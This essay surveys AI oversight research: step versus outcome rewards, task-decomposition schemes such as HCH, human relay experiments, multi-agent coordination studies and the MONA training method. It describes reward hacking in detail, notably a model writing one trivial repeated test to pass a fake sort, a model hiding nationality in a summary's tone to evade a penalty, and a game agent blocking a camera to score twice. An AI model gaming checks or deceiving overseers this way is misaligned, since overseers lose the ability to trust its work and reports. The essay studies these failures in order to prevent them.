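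Outcome rewards have remained common where software can check the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists mathematics, coding, games and simulations as examples. DeepSeek's recipe shows that a laboratory could build a strong reasoning model without anyone grading the model's steps, though it does not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divide their training between outcomes and steps.

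### Where developers grade reasoning now

DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning when it turned to mathematical proofs. A proof has no final number to check, only its reasoning. Lightman had predicted in his talk that step supervision would suit proofs for this reason, if laboratories could find enough experts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes training a model to find faults in proofs and adding a further check on whether the reported faults were real. DeepSeek then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As proofs became harder to check, DeepSeek used more computing power for verification instead of hiring more people to label them.

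For medicine and other subjects without simple answer keys, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a question about stones in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder. Suppose a developer gives five points for naming the most sensitive scan, four for explaining what the scan can detect, and one for stating the letter of the correct option. A response with only the letter earns one point out of ten, while one that also names the scan earns six. The developer gives credit for explanation but is still grading a finished response, as a teacher marks an essay. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that DeepSeek's 2026 model V4 learned hard-to-verify tasks from a similar kind of grader, which writes out its assessment and needs rubric-guided data.

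Other researchers apply rubrics to each step. *FaithMed* (2026) scores a medical system's searches and answers by how well they follow the evidence found so far, and compares each step with alternatives taken in a similar situation. *BioPRM* (2026) checks every step of a laboratory protocol and also judges the protocol as a whole. These studies begin to answer whether a method that worked in mathematics, where errors are fairly unambiguous, would carry over to medicine, law or biology, a question raised in *FindTheFlaws* (2025). But *PRO-Step* still describes research on step graders as concentrated on formal reasoning.

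Rubrics can fail much as step graders do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records graders giving full credit to responses that met only half of a two-part criterion or listed fewer items than required. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, researchers rewarded a model for writing critiques that resembled human ones, and it learned to repeat the same critique over and over. Its process score rose while its outcome score fell, so the researchers told the grader to check for repetition.

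Rewarding both the reasoning and the final answer can also help a model learn. In a controlled study of logic problems, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that training on final answers alone made a model worse at abductive reasoning, working back from observations to an explanation. Giving 20% of the weight to the reasoning reversed the decline.

Some developers now use results to decide which methods a grader should favour, somewhat as a coach learns from matches. *SkillCoach* (2026) revises the rubrics it uses to judge how AI agents carry out set procedures. It accepts a new rubric only if scores on an automatic outcome check do not fall and the evidence behind the grades improves. The models that judge the steps cannot alter the outcome scores, and a rubric is rejected if it only makes those models more confident.

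## The bureaucracy comparison and the dispute over dividing work

Coaches and step graders supervise one learner, who may become more capable than they are. A bureaucracy instead divides hard work among many people of ordinary ability. Several researchers have proposed building powerful AI systems this way, hoping that people could check every worker even if nobody could check the finished job. Their critics answer that real organizations handle hard problems badly, and that AI versions would do so for the same reasons.

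### Christiano's tree of copies

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described the purest version in 2016. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as a precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, roughly what someone would conclude after far more thought than one person can manage.

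Suppose a town asks Hugh whether to replace 2,000 lead water pipes this year, or to treat the water and replace them over ten years. He has 15 minutes, too little time to research the question, so he asks copies A and B narrower questions. Each asks two more copies. The table shows the answers from the bottom of the tree to the top, using invented numbers.

| Who answers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
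| Copy A1 | What does it cost to replace one pipe this year? | £3,000 |
| Copy A2 | How much more would the work cost if the town spread it over ten years? | 15% |
| Copy A | What would each plan cost? | £6.0 million this year, or £6.9 million over ten years |
| Copy B1 | How many young children live in the houses with lead pipes? | About 400 |
| Copy B2 | How often does treatment fail to bring lead below the legal limit? | In about one house in ten |
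| Copy B | How many children would the slower plan leave at risk at the start? | About 40 |
| Hugh | Which plan should the town choose? | Replace the pipes this year |

Copy B2 doesn't need to be told which town is asking or what a pipe costs. A supervisor who doubts the decision can read seven short exchanges and ask where the £3,000 came from.

Ought used a similar thought experiment, in which a person with 15 minutes can delegate to 100 fast copies, each of whom can delegate to 100 more. Two levels of delegation involve

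$$1 + 100 + 100^2 = 10{,}101$$

people, who together put in about 2,500 hours of thought while the person at the top waits 15 minutes. A third level brings the total above a million people.

Nobody can copy Hugh, so developers would have to approximate the tree. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed doing this in rounds. A person answers hard questions by dividing them among copies of the current model, and the next model learns to give the combined answers directly. The method needs no outside measure of success, and models trained with it learned complex behaviour on algorithmic problems.

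In principle, such a tree could compute anything a computer can. Ought (2018) reported that its engineer Derek Elkins had built a simple general-purpose computer out of questions and answers. Once people had worked through two small examples, the software could reuse their steps to evaluate any later expression. But Hugh still has to find the right steps for a new problem. Stuhlmüller gave an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook as a hard case. A student solves it with concepts she built up over many chapters, and a tree of people with 15 minutes each would have to write all of them down.

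The argument for control is that each copy works briefly on one question and passes on its answer in plain language. If the copies only answer what they are asked, a supervisor can follow the messages and see everything that influenced the result. Christiano did not know whether a tree could be both capable and faithful to Hugh's judgement. He expected a more guarded Hugh to be safer but to get less done.

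### Drexler's services and Bullock's machine officials

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued for specialists instead of copies. He objected that studies of advanced AI usually imagine a single mind pursuing its own goals, and he proposed thinking in terms of services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would count, even though it would need to know a great deal of history and engineering, because the limits apply to the task and not to the system's ability.

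Drexler later described how such systems could share a large project. Some models would propose plans, separate critics would compare them, people would choose one, and other agents would carry it out in small steps under schedules and budgets. For the lead pipes, the town council would choose among several plans, and an agent might receive only enough money for the first street.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that dividing a system this way either loses what makes it intelligent or leaves one component with enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again. A reader of *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler's essay on the arrangement, questioned whether having many parts makes a system easy to redirect, since corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts and their goals are notoriously hard for outsiders to change.

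Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, drew directly on the German sociologist Max Weber's early twentieth-century description of an ideal bureaucracy. Bullock proposed that AI systems could hold posts in such a bureaucracy as machine officials. His proposal adopts all six features Weber listed, while Christiano's and Drexler's designs share some of them.

| Weber's feature | Christiano's tree | Drexler's services |
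|---|---|---|
| Each post has fixed duties | Only for the length of one question | Yes |
| Higher posts supervise lower ones | Yes | Partly, since critics assess plans and people choose |
| Officials work through written documents | Yes, where copies exchange text | Yes, for plans |
| Officials have specialist training | No, everyone is Hugh | Yes |
| The post takes up the official's full working capacity | Yes, a copy does nothing else | Yes, within its task |
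| Officials follow general rules that they can learn | Only if the copies adopt some | Partly, through schedules, budgets and accountability mechanisms |

Bullock would control machine officials through training, certification, and incentives, and by having higher authorities decide which of them gain more influence. He imagined a future in which many AI systems improve gradually, and he was willing to give up some of their adaptability to keep them controllable. Weber's officials also had secure salaries and careers to protect, and machine officials would need a substitute, presumably something in their training.

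Bullock quotes Weber's warning that a bureaucracy is a precise instrument that will serve whatever interest controls it, and that once mature it is almost impossible to destroy. An AI bureaucracy that obeyed perfectly would therefore be only as safe as the people in charge. One reader of Bullock's proposal also doubted that such a bureaucracy would bind its own members. He cited Robert Moses, who rose through New York's public agencies and used their rules to gain great power. The reader argued that any scheme for controlling advanced AI should at least have been able to control Moses.

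### Wentworth's objection

Moses is a case of bad incentives, but John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a different complaint in a 2022 essay that he labelled deliberately one-sided. He wrote that most bureaucrats are decent people who honestly try to help, yet their organizations still perform badly. He blamed a shortage of good ways to divide a problem and of people who can coordinate the parts. Production lines make division look easy because someone has already worked out how to split the job.

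The lead pipes example shows how a tree of well-meaning copies can fail. Suppose copy B1, while counting children in the town's housing records, finds a plan to dig up most of the streets in three years to lay new sewers. Replacing the pipes at the same time would be far cheaper. But B1 was asked about children, so it leaves the plan out of its answer, and copy A1 never learns of it. The town then overpays even though every copy answered its own question correctly.

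An engineer in the discussion of Wentworth's essay described the same thing in product design. His teams of about ten people constantly explained things to one another, because the best fix for a laser problem might be a different algorithm, and the best fix for a chip problem might be finding out that the customer needed something else. He thought that using a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have made the project fail.

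An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute helps explain why this is hard to avoid. Following the political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, it treats bureaucracies as a way for people with limited minds to handle a complicated world. Bureaucracies coordinate at scale by compressing facts into summaries, which leave things out. Better-motivated officials would still have to summarize and guess what a colleague elsewhere might need.

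Wentworth argued that dividing work can align AI only if the large majority of real intellectual problems can be divided, so a steady supply of counterexamples would rule it out. This reasoning holds for someone who wants to build all advanced AI this way, but a developer who wants a checkable literature review needs to know only that literature reviews divide well.

### What happened when people divided tasks for Ought

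Ought tested the idea on people before language models were good enough to do the work. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, describe an experiment from autumn 2018 with 103 volunteer programmers. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems to solve by writing code. After ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and the program. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four.

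The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of an error in a single line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. One volunteer recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same volunteer made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Wentworth considered the outcome predictable. A participant had told him that players kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players. They had not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone, and they could not tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. Many puzzles also attracted too few players for a fair attempt.

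The result could hardly settle the dispute, because people on both sides had expected it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful than Wentworth about dividing work, had predicted before anyone played that ten-minute turns would make one of the harder puzzles nearly impossible. He guessed that the relay would be more than 50 times slower than he would be alone, because explaining a solution is difficult even between two copies of the same person. Relay was also a poor model of HCH, because its players worked one after another on the whole puzzle and nothing made them divide it into separate questions.

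Another set of experiments more closely resembled Christiano's tree. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten participants, many of them from AI research organizations. In most sessions, they answered reading-comprehension questions from an American college entrance exam, with about 90 seconds for each small piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought decided that strict time limits had made people frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write would be a better test. It tentatively concluded that dividing the work had proved "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and it expected the same participants to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

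Ought (2020) then tested whether people could check an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

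Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, using a pass mark chosen afterwards to give the best result. Other reasonable pass marks did much worse, and under some, 40% of the accepted claims were false.

Under one of those pass marks, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight cases the judges had not noticed that essential evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judge saw quotations from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats", but not the parts that made clear they were adults. No judge had a motive to get this wrong, and a more careful judge could have made the same mistake because the step did not contain the answer.

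These experiments support Wentworth's account of why divided work fails, since volunteers with no careers at stake ran into the problems he described. They are weaker evidence that it must fail, because most of the volunteers were new to dividing tasks and Ought stopped before anyone had practised for long.

### Which failures the replies address

Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, replied that copies of one person have no rival interests. Economists attribute much of the waste in organizations to people wanting different things, and most of that waste disappears from their models if everyone shares a goal. His reply is a good answer to failures of incentive, but it doesn't address the failure to mention the town's sewers, because copy B1 would gladly have mentioned them.

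Wentworth added that he had run into plenty of coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people, even though nearly all of them meant well. Another participant described housemates who spent hours each week negotiating rules during the Covid pandemic. They trusted one another completely, but life became much easier once each person paid a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The price helped because it let them see how much each outing mattered to the others. Dai answered that experience with human organizations cannot settle the question, because even friendly colleagues have some reason to claim credit and avoid blame.

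Wentworth also thought that persuasive errors would become a bigger problem as the tree grew, even if every copy had good intentions. A copy near the bottom might return an alarming argument that is wrong but persuasive. The copy above believes it and passes it up, and with enough branches the most persuasive errors reach the top. Using one person throughout may make this worse, since if one copy of Hugh believes a bad argument, the others probably will too.

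Another reply is that labour would be plentiful. Shah noted that if each worker asks two sub-questions, 100 rounds of training approximate a bureaucracy of about $2^{100}$ workers, or roughly $10^{30}$. At that scale it would not matter that a ten-minute question took Ought's volunteers two hours. Plentiful labour therefore answers the objection that dividing work takes too much of it. It fixes missing information only where more explanation would help, for instance if Hugh can assign a hundred extra copies to look for plans that might affect the price of the pipes, and even then somebody has to think of asking them. Wentworth also saw no reason to expect a huge bureaucracy to work better when real ones seem to get worse as they grow.

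Others suggested spending 90% or even 99% of the effort on checking, training and supervising the workers, which no human firm could afford. Checking on this scale would deal with most failures of incentive, because one of the many reviewers would probably catch a worker who distorted an answer. Its effect on failures of information depends on what the reviewers can see. A thousand reviewers who read only the words "kids" and "brats" could all misjudge the characters' ages. Wentworth objected that the tree would also have to do the supervising, and that designing good supervision is about as hard as the problem it was meant to solve.

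Shah's best reply was that a human organization has to teach its procedures to every new employee, while developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy of a model. Such a procedure might tell each copy to report anything unexpected that involves money, which would have alerted Hugh to the sewers. Wentworth accepted this difference, but said that if so much depended on it, researchers should put it at the centre of their proposals and test it on people now.

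### Evidence from teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents offer a cleaner test of dividing work than Dai could get from human organizations, because AI agents have no careers to protect. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each arrangement the same tools and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which is easy to divide. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each move depends on earlier ones.

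Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to communication. A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, while a team has to compress what its members learn into messages. This is the failure Wentworth describes, but without office politics. The financial result counts against his broader pessimism, though, because it shows large gains when the work can be divided well. The experiment also does not settle the reply about cheap labour, since sharing a fixed budget leaves less for each team member.

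Checking also limited errors, which multiplied by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator reviewed their work. But adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, dividing work will help performance less as models improve, and developers who want its safety benefits will increasingly have to accept lower performance.

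Larger teams can lose almost everything. *Silo-Bench* (2026) measures the cost of coordination by comparing the success rate of $k$ agents, $S_k$, with that of one agent who receives all the information, $S_1$:

$$\text{cost} = 1 - \frac{S_k}{S_1}$$

If a single agent solves 60% of the problems and a team solves 30%, the team has lost 50% of the single agent's performance. Pairs of agents lost 15% to 49%, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the harder tasks. The single agent did only modestly worse on those tasks than on the easy ones, so most of the loss came from coordination. Agents in bigger teams also communicated less, even though they needed to share more.

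Extra agents may add little as checkers if they all think alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), named after the finding that people pull less hard on a rope as their group grows, shows how to estimate from a small trial how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. Some teams reach a ceiling beyond which more agents add nothing. A developer planning to spend 99% of the effort on checking would want to know where that ceiling is.

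Bureaucratic structure can reduce how much communication a group needs. Fifty agents who all talk to one another form 1,225 pairs, while a tree of fifty needs only 49 links. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that structured coordination can help teams grow by limiting this overhead. The tree has fewer links because it fixes in advance who talks to whom. In the lead-pipe example, news of the sewers would therefore have to travel from B1 through B to Hugh and down through A to A1, and B1 would first have to realize that it mattered.

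## Approving plans like a manager, and the objection that no employee works this way

A bureaucracy loses information because it spreads a job over many workers. Developers could instead give a whole project to one capable AI system and have people judge its plans before anyone acts on them. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, proposed this as one way for an AI company in a hurry to make its systems less dangerous. Developers would ask the system for a plan that looks good to humans and reward it if the plan made sense to them, but rarely or never for how the plan turned out.

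Like Ought, Karnofsky worried that a system might earn rewards by tampering with whatever measures its results. A system that writes software, for instance, might corrupt the environment where developers test its code. If people score only the plan, such tampering earns the system nothing. The system can still mislead whoever reads the plan, but reading and approving a plan is much simpler than everything that might happen once people carry it out.

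### Hidden thinking between visible plans

A plan can look sensible to people who have no idea how the system arrived at it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, at first assumed that Karnofsky's version must limit how much a system could think unseen. It took a 7,000-word exchange of comments to correct him, as he recounts in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. A system could brainstorm for five hours in a way that no human could follow, and then propose to send a certain email. Byrnes concluded that this would still count, provided the system had no contact with people or the internet during those five hours. He describes the procedure roughly as follows:

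1. The system thinks in isolation, perhaps with a saved copy of the web.
2. It proposes one action in the outside world, such as sending the email.
3. For a small share of proposals, auditors stop and judge how good the action looks compared with alternatives, without carrying it out.
4. Developers use that verdict to adjust only the thinking that the system did since its previous proposal.
5. When there is no audit, a person or a simple program carries out the proposal, and the system starts thinking again.

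Ought wants people to understand each small piece of reasoning, so its version limits what any unseen computation can contribute. Karnofsky's version limits what training rewards but doesn't restrict how the model thinks. He treated legibility as a related but separate goal. For example, a system might give factory workers detailed instructions for a better solar panel, with no justification except that its instructions had worked before. A legible system would explain the engineering well enough for people to build the panel themselves.

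Byrnes considered the isolation essential, but Karnofsky replied that isolating a system seemed to him different from not reinforcing unwanted behaviour. He hoped that if developers avoided reinforcing such behaviour, it might not develop, even if the system had the opportunity for it.

The procedure also differs from requiring a manager's signature. A manager who must sign every purchase order can stop a bad purchase, but under this procedure most emails go out without anyone's permission. The audits influence what the system proposes in future, but they stop a harmful action only if it is among the few that someone checks.

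Byrnes accepted that the method solves the problem it was meant for. Without it, a system might gain a little money or influence unnoticed, do better at its task as a result, and learn from the reward to do it again. But he still worried about a system that behaves well throughout training and then seizes an opportunity that training never offered. To predict what auditors will approve, a system has to form expectations about the future, and he thought it would probably develop preferences about the future too. Karnofsky thought this noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding the wrong outcomes.

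### A price that organizations already pay

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the comparison with employment. He agreed that the alignment tax is huge if a supervisor slower than the system has to understand everything. Judging by results gets more done, but he called it a well-known way to lose control. He pointed out that organizations accept the same tax with people all the time. In his view, it plausibly loses them most of what many of the most capable people could produce, and they often decide that the alternative is worse.

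Suppose an engineer could finish a design in one week if nobody asked her any questions. Her employer makes her write up each decision and wait for two reviews, so the design takes four weeks. The employer gives up three-quarters of her output, and in return other people can find her mistakes and take over if she leaves. Many employers would accept this for a bridge, but not for a design whose mistakes would do little harm.

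Mowshowitz gave no measurements, and his argument shows only that people sometimes give up a lot for control, not that an AI company would do so while a rival did not. Unlike Karnofsky's auditors, the engineer's employer will also see whether the bridge stands up, and the engineer knows it.

### Why Byrnes thinks no employee works this way

Byrnes replied that Mowshowitz had misunderstood how strange the arrangement is. The AI system Byrnes describes cares only about how its next proposal would look if someone audited it. This is stranger than an employee not caring whether a project succeeds, or having to explain each step to a boss. Both are common, and Byrnes thought explaining each step would be annoying but probably doable.

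To convey this, he asks readers to imagine writing an email in the sincere belief that the world will end just before they press Send. Their boss will then read the email at the gates of heaven, decide whether sending it would have been right for the project, and send them to heaven or hell. The world doesn't end, but they believe the same thing about the next email. Such a person would care whether the recipient replied only to the extent that the boss had considered the reply in advance.

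Real employees may be lazy, corrupt or short-sighted, but they know that they will meet the boss next week and face a performance review next quarter. An engineer who asks a supplier a pointless question has to deal with the answer, and if she hides a problem in March, she may have to explain it in June. Managers rely on these consequences without arranging them, because anyone who stays in a job has to live with the results of earlier work. Byrnes gives two examples of what would go wrong without these consequences.

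A system designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This might be an excellent question, but an auditor can't tell without knowing a great deal about metallurgy and the design so far. Because the system has no reason to advance the project except her approval, she has to pick out the useful question from perhaps a thousand or a million similar ones, rather than just recognize that it is reasonable.

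Some invented numbers show how hard that is. Suppose the system could ask 1,000 plausible questions, of which one would help. The auditor would approve the useful question 95% of the time, and would mistakenly approve 5% of the others. If the system chooses at random among questions she would approve, its chance of asking the useful one is about

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 999} \approx 0.02$$

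A human engineer with the same auditor would do far better, because she needs the tempering temperature for a calculation on Monday and would ask for it whether or not anyone audited her. The auditor only has to stop her from doing something foolish. Byrnes expects a project run by the AI system to go worse than if the boss did it herself, unless the auditor redoes much of the project in each audit.

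Long audits may still be practical, since developers need to audit only a sample of proposals. If auditors spend 100 hours on one proposal in every 10,000, the average is 36 seconds per proposal. Karnofsky had noted that this kind of care is most feasible when a system can learn from very few verdicts. The system would have to learn what makes a question useful in general from a few verdicts on bolts, and nobody knows how well that would work.

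A system designing a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, proposes to spend $225 on the official American standard for laser safety. It says it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for a certain kind of pulse. An auditor can check whether she is unsure about the calculation herself, but she can't check whether the system is. It might already know the answer and give this explanation only because auditors like it.

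The value of the purchase depends on what the system knows. If a mistake about the limit would cost $50,000 to fix, the standard is worth buying whenever the chance of a mistake without it exceeds

$$\frac{225}{50{,}000} = 0.45\%$$

An auditor would probably approve such a cheap purchase without thinking hard. The problem is serious when the information costs as much as the mistake might, as when the system proposes a $30,000 laboratory test. An employee who claims to be uncertain to get the test will look bad if colleagues later find the answer in her notes. The AI system gets its reward when it makes the proposal, so it loses nothing if someone finds out afterwards. Byrnes concludes that developers can train a system to ask for information that looks likely to resolve its confusion, but not for information that actually does.

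He also expects the system to miss good actions whose merits people can't see. The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant.

Byrnes therefore expected a very large alignment tax, possibly so large that the system could achieve nothing significant. But he was thinking of future systems that learn by trial and error somewhat as a human brain does, and he warned that his argument might not apply to large language models. For the systems of the time, he thought the tax might be zero or even negative. He also still worried that there were good answers to his complaints that he had failed to find.

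A language model has been trained on millions of examples of people pursuing projects sensibly, so it may ask about the tempering temperature because a good engineer would. Auditors would then be correcting a system that already tends to do useful things, which is closer to ordinary management. But the system could have learned bad habits the same way, and approval might not remove them.

### MONA, the worked-out version

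In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method and tested it. They called the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval because the AI is trained to optimize one step ahead, while the overseer looks further ahead. The senior author, Rohin Shah, had defended divided work against Wentworth.

Suppose a system is at step $i$ of a task, in a situation $s_i$, and has to choose an action $a$. Slightly simplified, the two training methods look for the actions that maximize these quantities:

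$$\text{Ordinary reinforcement learning:} \quad r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

$$\text{MONA:} \quad r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over what might happen next. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore credits an action with everything that follows from it. MONA replaces that sum with $r^{A}$, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's prospects, and adds it to the immediate reward $r^{I}$.

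In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that a system can learn long plans through either "foresight via optimization" or "foresight via reward". In MONA, it learns only plans whose value the overseer could see in advance, and the overseer must not check what actually happened before giving approval. The overseer may listen to the system's own explanation, hold a forecasting exercise, or spend thousands of hours on research.

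Scoring each step is not enough by itself. If training adds up the scores of all the steps, an early step still earns credit for making later steps score well. Suppose a system first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The developers score the tests for being valid and correct, and the program by the share of those tests it passes. With invented scores, the choice of tests looks like this:

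| Tests the system writes | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | What ordinary training maximizes | What MONA maximizes when the system writes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One easy test repeated ten times | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests. MONA gives the system no reason to prefer them, even though the overseer has failed to notice that they are worthless. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, under MONA, a system has an incentive to control its current situation and rewards, including the overseer's approval, but not later situations or rewards.

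### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues ran the programming example with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 1,149 simple problems. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the model given ordinary training had learned to cheat. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned any list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA model received less of the reward the developers measured, but did better on separate tests that neither model had seen.

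In another experiment, the model summarized an application for a $5,000 loan and then decided, from the summary alone, whether to approve it. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

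A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to describe English applicants in a more doubtful tone than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and used the tone to decide. It scored almost perfectly, and penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

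This result is relevant to the alignment tax because it shows that a method can do a better job while earning less of a faulty reward. MONA earned less than half as much reward as the ordinary model, but all of the difference came from discrimination that the developers were trying to prevent.

The penalty for mentioning nationality mattered little. The researchers once accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid nationality in the tone of the summary. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

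MONA also failed when approval depended on results. In one version, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model decide each loan from the summary and used the outcome as the approval score. The model quickly learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy responded to nationality. Karnofsky's rule against rewarding outcomes therefore has to cover simulated outcomes as well as real ones.

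The last experiment used a simple game so that tasks could take up to 50 steps. A camera watches a hole in the corner of a four-by-four grid. The designers want the player to push one box into the hole, after which the camera ends the game. A player that blocks the camera first can push in both boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures from the data DeepMind released and adds a test in which a trained model provides the approval.

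| Training | Cheated | Did what the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from a trained model, best short run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a program that had already computed the ideal way to play. Real overseers won't have such a program, so the last row is closer to practice. Heath's player never cheated but usually failed to do the task. He trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the DeepMind experiment, and attributes the failure to too little training. The result is therefore weak evidence both for a large alignment tax and for the claim that a trained model can safely stand in for the overseer.

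In a further test, DeepMind started with a player that always cheated, and MONA trained the cheating out of it. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping the system from discovering the cheat. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected two models under ordinary training to collude in a series of auctions, but neither training method produced stable collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

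### How far the results answer Byrnes

Byrnes's objection concerns projects like the aircraft one, in which the system knows far more about the work so far than the overseer does. None of these experiments resembles such a project. The programming and loan tasks had two steps each, and an overseer could read everything relevant in a minute or so. The game was longer, but its overseer knew the value of every position.

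In the DeepMind paper, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA system earns at least as much reward as an expert would by herself, provided that approval accurately reflects the reward she would go on to earn if she took over after each action. The theorem assumes that the expert has knowledge Byrnes thinks she will lack, so it doesn't contradict his prediction that the system would do worse than the boss. In the bolt example, the auditor can't say how well she would do after the email, because she doesn't know what the system has learned about the design.

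Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA has a drawback, and write that a move like AlphaGo's would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025. They designed it for much more capable systems, whose strategies people could no longer check. A reader of their blog post asked why companies had not adopted MONA if it worked so well. One of the researchers declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but said that serious reward hacking was still rare and that MONA often gets less of the measured reward.

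The same discussion describes how an overseer could keep up with a longer task. If a system is booking a restaurant table and the overseer carelessly approves a click on the menu, the overseer should next approve going back. The author recommended letting the overseer see the whole history of the task, and even the immediate result of each click. The system still optimises only for its next approval, but the overseer remembers what the task is for. This should work well for booking a table, but for an aeroplane the history might take months to read.

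Other readers asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to cheat on, and for a comparison with letting the overseer choose the actions. The authors said that the core team had moved on to other work and that they hoped others would continue. Heath's study is a start, but he notes that it covers only one game with small training budgets.

### What approval in advance can replace

Farquhar and colleagues use a spotlight as their main image and don't rest their case on a comparison with managers. People can judge what a system does within the spotlight, and MONA gives the system no incentive to leave it. The title of their blog post refers to "managed myopia", and the paper warns of a principal-agent problem, but that problem is between the overseer and any forecaster she hires. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the slanted loan summaries and correctly predict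 a high score without telling her why.

A reader suggested a closer human parallel from economic models in which each generation makes its own choices and places no value on the welfare of the next. The authors agreed it was related. A MONA system resembles a series of people who each make one decision and leave, so only the manager stays for the whole project.

This arrangement gives up part of what makes management work. An employee who will still be there next month has reasons to choose steps that pay off later, to admit what she doesn't know, and to avoid leaving a mess she would have to clean up. Because of this, and because the two have learned how far to trust each other, a manager can approve her plans without fully understanding them. Approval in advance does not by itself create those incentives or that trust. Mowshowitz's comparison accounts for the effort of explaining work to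 a supervisor, which organizations do accept, but it leaves out the loss of the worker's own interest in the result, which organizations take care to preserve.

A continuing relationship also creates some of the problems that Karnofsky wanted to avoid. An employee who expects to stay can hide a fault until after her review, make herself hard to replace, or win a manager's confidence to abuse it later. She gains from these only because she cares about what happens later, so the indifference that Byrnes finds so strange removes the incentive for all three. The loan and programming experiments show this effect in small cases. The benefit requires only that someone judge each step before its results are known, and that training not pass later rewards back to that step.

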